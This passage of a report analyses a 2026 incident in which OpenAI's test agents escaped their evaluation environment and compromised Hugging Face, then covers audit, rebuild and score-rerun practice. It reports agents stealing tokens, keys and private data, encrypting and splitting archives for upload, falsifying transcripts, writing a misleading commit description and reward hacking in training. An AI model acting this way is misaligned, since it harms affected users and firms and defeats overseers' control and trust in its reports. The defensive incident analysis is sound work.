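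The agents also moved data in ways that would not stand out in flow records. OpenAI reports that one run downloaded a private 16 MB CyberGym archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public Hugging Face dataset. If the split was even, each part was about 3 MB, a common size for uploads to a hub.

Hugging Face's count of five customer datasets is hard to check. OpenAI's report describes several separate thefts of private data, including this archive, the 731 MB CyberGym file, and rows from a model evaluation dataset. These could all belong to the same five datasets, but OpenAI does not name the datasets, so the number cannot be confirmed from its report.

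### What the agents changed

Hugging Face's notice of 16 July described its container images and packages as verified, but reported only "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and Spaces. The second statement is weaker, and the available evidence explains why.

| Evidence | What it supported at Hugging Face | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Digests | Published images and packages matched the expected versions | Whether the expected versions were clean |
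| Commit histories | No unauthorised change reached released software | Whether an account's owner made a change |
| Database audit log | The compromised machines wrote nothing to the internal database | Changes made from machines outside the search |
| Network flow records | Nobody copied the database in bulk | The content of a transfer |

Digests help only if the investigator has a list from before the intrusion that the intruder could not edit. If an intruder had already altered the build system, it will produce a malicious package and record a correct digest for it, so a matching digest is evidence that a package is safe only if the build that produced it can be trusted.

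**Commit histories** record each saved change to a repository, with its author and time. Each commit's identifier is a hash that depends partly on the previous commit, so an intruder who alters a file in an old commit also changes every later identifier. Anyone with an earlier copy of the repository can notice this. But an intruder with a stolen token can add a new commit that appears to come from the account's owner.

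The main weakness in the evidence about public files is that it relies on users to identify changes they did not make. The agents held tokens belonging to 14 users. To check those accounts, investigators would have to list every change made with the tokens and ask each owner which changes were genuine. For tokens the investigators did not know about, Hugging Face depended on users to review their own accounts.

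Reviewers also have to check what a commit does rather than rely on its description, which an intruder may have written. Wijk and colleagues found that the agent that opened the draft change in Hugging Face's private code had given it an inaccurate, harmless-sounding description.

That draft is also hard to reconcile with noze's report that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. OpenAI says that agents modified a private repository, and that someone later closed the draft and deleted its branch. Dubach's account doesn't conflict with this, because he reports only that no unauthorised commit "shipped through its software supply chain". A review of the current branches would have missed a deleted one, so investigators also need the hub's separate log of branch creation and deletion.

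Flow records provide little evidence of whether anyone altered a file. They could help indirectly by showing that a compromised machine never contacted the servers that store public files, but the published accounts cite them only as evidence against bulk copying.

### Notifying the people affected

Hugging Face published its notice three days after the agents' last recorded action, before it had finished checking whether customer data was affected. It promised to contact affected customers and partners directly. The early notice let users replace their tokens while the audit continued, although the company later had to correct its description of how the agents got in.

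A hub may not be able to reach everyone affected. The agents also used accounts and machines at other companies, whose owners needed to hear from OpenAI, Modal or the storage provider. An audit should therefore list the outside services that appear in the logs and name who is responsible for contacting each one.

### When hosted AI models refuse to help

Hugging Face used AI agents to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials and separate decoys from real effects. It estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. According to noze, two commercial models, Claude Opus and Fable, had refused the work. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's choice of a Chinese model to replace them drew more attention than the break-in.

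The replacement, GLM-5.2, is an open-weight model: its developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Hugging Face used a quantised version to decode the agents' hidden messages and to help build a tool for reading the record of their actions. Because the company ran the model on its own machines, the attack data, including working passwords, stayed in-house.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, but said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Others used the case to argue for looser limits. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who saw no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. In his newsletter The Batch, Andrew Ng called the incident a clear example of how open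 models make cyber defence easier. Both men also argued against proposals to restrict open-weight models.

Providers have these restrictions because an attacker can claim to be an incident responder, and a provider that sees only the request usually cannot check. The July incident gives the restrictions some support, since OpenAI had switched off its classifiers for the tests. Wijk and colleagues thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not study whether they would have prevented the attack.

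Attackers can use open-weight models too, and the developer cannot withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The article also covers Z.ai's August release of GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face used. With the release, Z.ai offered to scan open-source maintainers' code for flaws using a GLM model. This may help them prevent an intrusion, but it is not a service for investigating one.

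Providers can also make exceptions for defenders they know. OpenAI's classifiers at first obstructed Wijk and colleagues, who were working on its premises at its invitation. OpenAI then gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers, and they called this version crucial for their work. A hub could seek similar access in advance through the providers' trusted-access programmes. That would deal with refusals, but the hub would still have to send its attack logs and any passwords in them to another company. A local model is therefore worth preparing even if hosted models begin to refuse less often.

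Running a large model to analyse logs may be expensive. A reader of Hugging Face's notice asked whether a small organisation could do useful analysis with a much smaller model, and another replied that GLM-5.2 fits on four small AI computers. Neither reported a test, so an organisation should try its chosen model on logs from an old incident and count how many of the known secrets and actions it finds.

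Such a test is also needed because a model that agrees to help can still get the analysis wrong. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol and reported several errors. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. When it summarised the draft change with the misleading description, it did not make clear that the agent had acted maliciously. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first might have exaggerated how worrying the behaviour was.

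### Activity that began in May

Hugging Face's reconstruction covers 9 to 13 July. In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller reported that OpenAI's agents had been active on the hub eight weeks before that period. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, he found that they had taken over two user accounts and sent unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers from 13 May.

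Wiedermann-Moeller and other researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were testing parts of Hugging Face's network for a way in. They found no sign that the agents had succeeded, and neither they nor OpenAI found a link to the July attack. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne said the activity matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee". Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale Collective also attributed the activity to the agents.

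OpenAI replied that its August report had already disclosed the event of 13 May, when an agent used an exposed token to look for a missing file. The researchers said the probing seemed to go further. OpenAI's investigation had covered the right date but apparently missed some of what the agents did that day, so searching a longer period would not have been enough. Investigators also need to search for every action taken with each exposed token.

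The discovery does not contradict Hugging Face's main findings, but those findings depend on the dates they cover. The statement that agents read five datasets between 9 and 13 July does not cover May. Hugging Face did not respond to Reuters, so it is unclear whether it has since checked the earlier period.

In July Hugging Face had little reason to check its logs as far back as 13 May, because it did not know who the intruder was. An audit should start from the earliest time the intruder could have had access, and investigators should move that date back if new evidence points to earlier access. They can do this only if the logs still exist. A hub that kept logs for 60 days would have deleted those of 13 May on 12 July, while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

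Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching the probing in May could have prevented the July attack. This is plausible, since the discovery would have alerted both companies to the danger, but OpenAI saw other warnings in May and June and did not stop its tests for long. Outsiders have also been first to recognise some of the agents' other activity. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned its AI was behind malicious activity on RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after the Nightingale Collective found it.

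### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues carried out the only detailed outside review of the agents' behaviour, spending six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the influence of ExploitGym. The review's scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

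The formal period began on 26 June, but Redwood Research notes that nearly all the data dated from 7 to 13 July.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This could easily make the agents look more focused on Hugging Face than they were. After the reviewers pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI used a simpler rule and provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had been running ExploitGym and had interacted with the main message board. The two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts in total.

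The reviewers tested this collection by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they concluded that their agents accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. If the true share were 95%, the standard error would be:

√(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.022

The estimate could therefore be wrong by about four percentage points in either direction, which would not change the overall conclusion. But the test could not detect messages missing from the board, because they could not be sampled. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its container had been reset.

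Agents had falsified parts of 7% of the transcripts, or at least 96. The reviewers found these cases with an AI classifier, which missed at least one they already knew about, so the true number is probably higher. All the false entries they found were small, obvious tests of the method. Alterations on this scale would hardly affect the estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack, but they matter more when an argument depends on a single line in one transcript.

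Critics object that OpenAI had too much control for the review to count as independent. OpenAI agreed the questions, supplied the data, could remove non-public information from the report, and would decide whether to invite the reviewers back. It also limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The reviewers could not run the internal model responsible for about 95% of the activity. They used the other model involved in the attack to analyse the transcripts.

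Wijk and colleagues disclosed all these conditions. They were unpaid but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They said they had noted in the report any other removals by OpenAI that were important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

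The objections are strongest where the review had to rely on AI judgement, such as its account of the agents' motives, or on the absence of evidence, such as its failure to find subtle alterations. They cast less doubt on the basic facts, because the reviewers could compare two separate records, the message board and the transcripts. The transcripts also show the agents losing access to Hugging Face on 13 July, when the company says it cut them off.

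The review cannot confirm that Hugging Face's public files are intact, because the extent of the compromise was outside its scope. Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists, and OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings, but each was working for a company involved in the incident. After Hugging Face published its timeline, noze still listed independent forensic confirmation as missing.

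## Rebuilding systems and restoring trust in files and scores

An audit can show which machines an intruder controlled, but it can rarely prove that nothing is still hidden on them. The owner can clean a machine by finding and removing whatever the intruder left, or rebuild it by erasing it and reinstalling everything from a trusted copy. Cleaning is usually quicker and keeps the machine's data and settings, but it works only if the search finds everything the intruder left. Rebuilding doesn't rely on that search, but the copy must be clean.

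### When rebuilding is worth the cost

Suppose staff have cleaned a machine, and p is the probability that a foothold remains. If C is the cost of rebuilding the machine and L is the loss from missing a foothold, rebuilding is worthwhile when:

p × L > C, which means p > C ÷ L

In an invented example, a rebuild takes 40 hours of staff time, and a missed foothold leads to a second intrusion that takes 8,000 hours to handle. Rebuilding saves time on average if the chance of a missed foothold is above 40 ÷ 8,000, or 0.5%. An engineer who is 99% sure that the machine is clean should still rebuild it, because the remaining 1% chance is above that threshold.

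Investigators will struggle to reach 99.5% certainty if the machine holds several doubtful files. Suppose an analyst is 99.9% sure that each file is harmless. With six such files, and assuming that the judgements are independent, the chance that at least one is a foothold is:

1 − 0.999⁶ ≈ 0.6%

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) advises organisations that already estimate risks to use the same methods during an incident, and to have criteria for choosing a response. It helps to agree on the risk threshold for a response before an incident, because staff under pressure to restore a service have a reason to underestimate the risk.

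### The decision to rebuild a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure

Lee's article for SANS gives another reason, besides the rootkit-like benchmark code, for preferring to rebuild machines after the July intrusion rather than cleaning them. To clean a machine, staff need to know what the intruder did to it, but the agents had filled the record of the attack with monologues and invented evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends rebuilding from known-good images over reconstructing steps that may never have happened.

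The figure of roughly a third comes from Lee. The alliance's press release gives no figure, and Hugging Face said in its July notice only that it had rebuilt "the compromised nodes". Lee does not say whether he means a third of the machines, clusters or services.

The highest published count of machines that the agents fully controlled is eleven. If those eleven had been a third of the total, Hugging Face would have had only 33 machines, which is implausible for a service of its size. The rebuild therefore probably included many machines on which nobody had confirmed a takeover.

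The decision rule supports going that far. The agents had administrator rights across clusters, so they could have altered machines without anyone finding traces. Hugging Face's actual costs are unknown, but on a server with unexplained, rootkit-like files, cleaning would be the better choice only if a missed foothold cost fairly little.

The same rule can justify leaving the other two-thirds in place. Suppose 200 machines remain and each has a 0.1% chance of holding a foothold. Rebuilding them all would take 8,000 hours and prevent an expected loss of 1,600 hours, so leaving them saves time on average. However, the chance that at least one machine holds a foothold is still 18%, and the company would have to keep watching all of them.

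Automation can reverse this result. If each rebuild takes four hours, all 200 take 800 hours, which is half the expected loss. The Cloud Security Alliance lists "immutable infrastructure", in which staff replace servers instead of modifying them, among the practices that worked in July. A company that already runs its servers this way can justify rebuilding them on much weaker evidence.

### The order of work

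A rebuild can fail if staff do the right things in the wrong order. A safe sequence is:

1. **Contain the intrusion.** Stop the programs responsible and cut the affected machines off from the network and from one another.
2. **Revoke credentials.** Disable every password and token the intruder could have read, whether or not there is any sign of use.
3. **Replace signing keys.** Make every service refuse tokens signed with the old keys.
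4. **Rebuild from verified images.** Give new credentials only to machines that staff have rebuilt.
5. **Check the result.** Compare the installed software with the expected digests, and try the intruder's routes again.
6. **Reconnect.** Restore one service at a time, with a named person approving each step.
7. **Watch.** Look for any attempt to return, including attempts to use the old credentials.

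If staff put a new password on a machine that the intruder still controls, the intruder can read that one too. Containment therefore comes first, and staff don't issue new credentials until the fourth step.

Companies routinely replace signing keys, but the usual procedure is unsafe after a theft. In a planned replacement, services accept both the old and new keys until existing tokens expire. After a theft, this overlap would also keep forged tokens working. Immediately rejecting the old key blocks the forged tokens, but it also disconnects every legitimate user and service whose token was signed with that key.

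Replacing a signing key can also cancel tokens that nobody has listed. On 9 July, OpenAI's package mirror issued access tokens that were valid for a year and not tied to any account. Deleting the agents' accounts would not have cancelled these tokens, but replacing the key that signed them would have.

User tokens are harder to replace because they are stored in other people's software. *Hugging Face AI platform reports breach of authentication secrets*, by BeyondMachines, describes a breach in May 2024 that exposed secrets belonging to Spaces applications. Hugging Face revoked the affected tokens, emailed their owners and recommended that all users switch to fine-grained tokens, which give access only to chosen repositories. In July 2026 it again asked all users to replace their tokens. Revoking every token at once would have been safer, but it would have stopped any evaluation pipeline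 that used one.

The US government's Cybersecurity Framework also treats checking and reconnecting as separate steps. The software company ManageEngine quotes the framework's requirement that an organisation verify the integrity of restored systems and confirm that they are operating normally. A server that operates normally may still fail the integrity check, because an attacker can keep hidden access without disrupting it.

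For the last step, Lee recommends planting fake credentials and servers as tripwires, because agents have trouble telling them from real ones. Staff should also keep recording attempts to use revoked passwords, since an attempt shows that somebody still has a copy.

### Finding an image to rebuild from

A digest recorded before the intrusion can confirm that an image has not changed since, but it is harder to choose how far back to go. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts on 9 July, although outside researchers found agent activity on the hub from 13 May. An image from early May is less likely to contain anything the agents added, but it lacks two months of security fixes and still has the flaws the agents exploited. It is better to review the source code, fix the flaws and build a new image.

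The build system may itself be compromised, and reproducible builds offer a way to check. A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source code, tools and instructions gets an identical file. Two teams can then build the image on separate machines and compare digests. If the digests match, an intruder could have added something during the build only by compromising both machines in the same way.

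Many programs do not build reproducibly without extra work. A build may record the current time or process files in a different order each time, so two clean builds can have different digests. A company that waits until after an intrusion to fix this will find it hard to tell a harmless difference from a malicious one.

A signed build attestation is easier to obtain, but an attack on AI software packages showed that malware can have one too. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *CSA Post-Mortem Confirms 172-Package AI Supply Chain Campaign*, attackers compromised 172 packages and 5,561 GitHub repositories, including the official software kit of the AI company Mistral. They also obtained valid attestations at SLSA Build Level 3, which requires a build platform that resists tampering. A company that rebuilt its servers at that time could have installed malware with valid attestations.

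Reproducible builds would have exposed code added during the build, but not code already in the source repository, because both teams would have built it into their images. Someone still has to review the source, and the attackers tried to make this difficult by submitting 5,718 changes in six hours, about 16 a minute. Tech Jack Solutions advises companies to review everything their build systems processed from the affected repositories in that period.

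### Why OpenAI's first rebuild failed

OpenAI's rebuilt package mirror came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it less than 47 hours later. Three attempts to reach outside addresses had failed on the first day, which was encouraging but only weak evidence that the mirror blocked internet access.

The decision rule assumes that rebuilding removes the danger. If r is the probability that the intruder gets back in after a rebuild, and p is now the probability of a return after cleaning alone, rebuilding is worthwhile only when:

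(p − r) × L > C

At OpenAI, r was high because the new mirror ran the same product, which had other unknown flaws, and was still connected to the internet. The agents also still had impossible tasks. Suppose p was 50% and r was 45%. With the hours assumed earlier, the rebuild would take 40 hours and save an expected 400, but there would still be a 45% chance of another intrusion. In such cases, the owner has to change the design as well as reinstall the software.

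*The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes three successive groups of agents at OpenAI, each emerging from the remains of the one before. This image obscures an important difference in what survived.

Reinstalling the mirror in the first rebuild did not remove the behaviour, because a model had already learned it. According to OpenAI, the agents that started the new message board on 8 July ran on a model trained while the earlier board and internet route were available.

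The later compromise relied on leftover files. On 19 July, another run found key material in the mirror, including the mirror's signing key, which agents had stolen on 13 July. The key still worked, so the agents in that run could create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them.

Deleting the files would have kept that run from getting the key, but it would not have removed other copies, and agents had also sent the key to a site outside OpenAI. Only replacing the key would have made every copy useless. OpenAI had not yet noticed the theft, so no one had started the work that would have led to replacing it.

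These intervals also show how long staff need to keep watching after a repair. Agents got through the rebuilt mirror after almost two days and reused the stolen key after six days, so a first day without incident is little evidence that a repair has worked.

### What OpenAI rebuilt after 19 July

The second repair covered far more than the mirror. The table compares it with the first.

| Part of the system | First repair, 5–6 July | Later repair, from 20 July |
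|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Rebuilt with known flaws blocked | Removed from the research platform |
| Servers behind the mirror | No rebuild reported | Reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding the cluster, database and storage |
| Outgoing network access | Limited the requests agents could make through the mirror | Initially blocked for all runs |
| Security tests | Resumed on 7 July | Blocked ExploitGym and required separate approval for other tests |
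| Research model | Remained in use | Shut down, with its weights locked |

NIST distinguishes mitigating a risk, such as by fixing a vulnerability, from avoiding it by removing the part of the system that is open to attack. The first repair mitigated the risk from the mirror. Removing the mirror avoided that risk, but the runs then needed another source of software, which can have its own flaws.

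Responders also deleted the accounts and programs they knew the agents had created. This limited the immediate danger, but the agents had held administrator rights over the whole cluster and could have created others that responders didn't know about. Rebuilding the cluster and its storage made finding them all less important. OpenAI's August report says the rebuild had started but gives no completion date.

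OpenAI is restoring models and workloads case by case, with restricted network access and closer monitoring. Its new incident plan will also specify who can approve a restart, which is useful because the 7 July restart happened before leaders understood how agents had been using the mirror.

### Which models, datasets and images to check

The decision rule also applies to files. Even a tiny chance of tampering justifies regenerating a dataset preview, because a hub can do that in seconds. The hub cannot retrain a stranger's model, so it has to look for evidence that the model file is intact.

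| Item | Treatment after a compromise | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset previews and converted copies | Delete and regenerate | A compromised worker may have produced them |
| Cached packages and container images | Delete and fetch again by digest | A cache can hold a false file under a trusted name |
| Published models and datasets | Compare with an earlier digest or the publisher's own copy | The hub cannot recreate them |
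| Benchmark targets and scorers | Rebuild from the maker's source and generate new flags | Altered versions produce false results |
| Private benchmark answers | Treat as exposed | Deleting one copy does not remove the others |

Previews and converted copies are easy to overlook because no user uploaded them. The agents ran code on 41 dataset workers and could have used them to write false rows into a converted dataset without changing the original. There is no evidence that they did, but a check of only users' uploads would miss such a change, and anyone training a model on the converted copy would use the altered data.

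The cached images at OpenAI also needed to be replaced. The agents' false CyberGym image remained in the mirror under a trusted name. Staff could empty the cache and download the originals, so there was no point in inspecting every other image for a similar substitution.

A hub with 2.7 million models cannot ask every publisher to check files by hand. It could start with the repositories that the stolen tokens gave write access to, then move to files that changed during the intrusion, then to the most downloaded models. If the publisher no longer has the original file and no independent digest exists, the hub can label the file unverified. When a hub finds an altered file, it should publish the altered file's digest so that people who have already downloaded it can recognise it.

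### Which scores to withdraw and rerun

An evaluator should withdraw a score if the agents could have used outside help and the records do not rule it out. At OpenAI, this includes scores from the ExploitGym runs from 8 July. Results from earlier runs that used the mirror also need review, because agents had been exchanging messages there since May and had controlled it since 26 June.

The message board could have lowered some scores as well as raised others. Many agents abandoned their assigned tasks to join the attack on Hugging Face, and some crashed their own targets. These agents may have failed tasks they could otherwise have solved.

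Suppose a model passes 120 of 500 tasks. Its agents used a message board in 100 of the runs and passed 30 of those. If all 30 passes were false, the score should be 90 out of 500, or 18%. If the agents would have passed all 100 tasks without the distraction, it should be 190 out of 500, or 38%. The evaluator reruns all 100 on a repaired platform, and the model passes 25:

(90 + 25) ÷ 500 = 23%

Rerunning only the 30 suspicious passes would have biased the result, because the score could fall but never rise. The evaluator should also rerun a random sample of the 400 unaffected tasks. If those results change by more than chance would explain, the new platform has made the test easier or harder, and the evaluator should rerun all 500 tasks.

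False failures are especially dangerous in a safety test. OpenAI uses ExploitGym to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a score lowered by false failures could lead it to choose safeguards that are too weak. Until the rerun is complete, the company should plan for the upper end of the range, 38% in this example.

Rerunning an evaluation cannot repair a benchmark whose answers have leaked. The agents copied private CyberGym material to several places, and a model later trained on a copy may score well because it has memorised the answers. This affects every developer that uses the benchmark, including those with no part in the July incident. The benchmark's maker has to replace the exposed tasks. Evaluators who want to compare older models with newer ones then have to retest the older models on the new tasks.

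### How to treat models trained in the affected period

Shutting down the research model took longer than blocking the test. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved and models derived from it. It moved the checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys that protect them.

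A digest can confirm that nobody has altered a checkpoint, but it cannot show what the model learned during training. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs and found a training exercise in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent copied the original and received a reward. Serious cases of unauthorised information-sharing between agents also rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model.

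A developer can discard such a model, return to an earlier checkpoint, or train the model further to correct the behaviour. An earlier checkpoint is the closest equivalent to a clean image. OpenAI might choose one from before 20 April, when agents first wrote a file of their own to the mirror.

A checkpoint's date alone would not make it safe. OpenAI believes agents began to improvise message boards because it had trained them to cooperate through an official messaging tool. A model trained from an older checkpoint with the same tasks and rewards could learn the same habit, even if the mirror worked perfectly. The developer therefore has to repair the training tasks before it restarts training.

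Developers also need to trace a model's descendants, including models that started from its weights or learned from its output. The agents that used the leftover key on 19 July ran on a model from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing for release. OpenAI says the two models had different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. This makes Astra less likely to have had the same habits, but only testing Astra could show whether it did. OpenAI now plans to evaluate internal models throughout their development, including "teachers" whose output it uses to train others.

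Tests can limit the remaining risk but not eliminate it. If a model makes no attempt to break out in 1,000 test runs, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, an evaluation with 20,000 runs would include about 60 attempts. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test. A developer that keeps such a model should continue to isolate it as it would an untrusted one.
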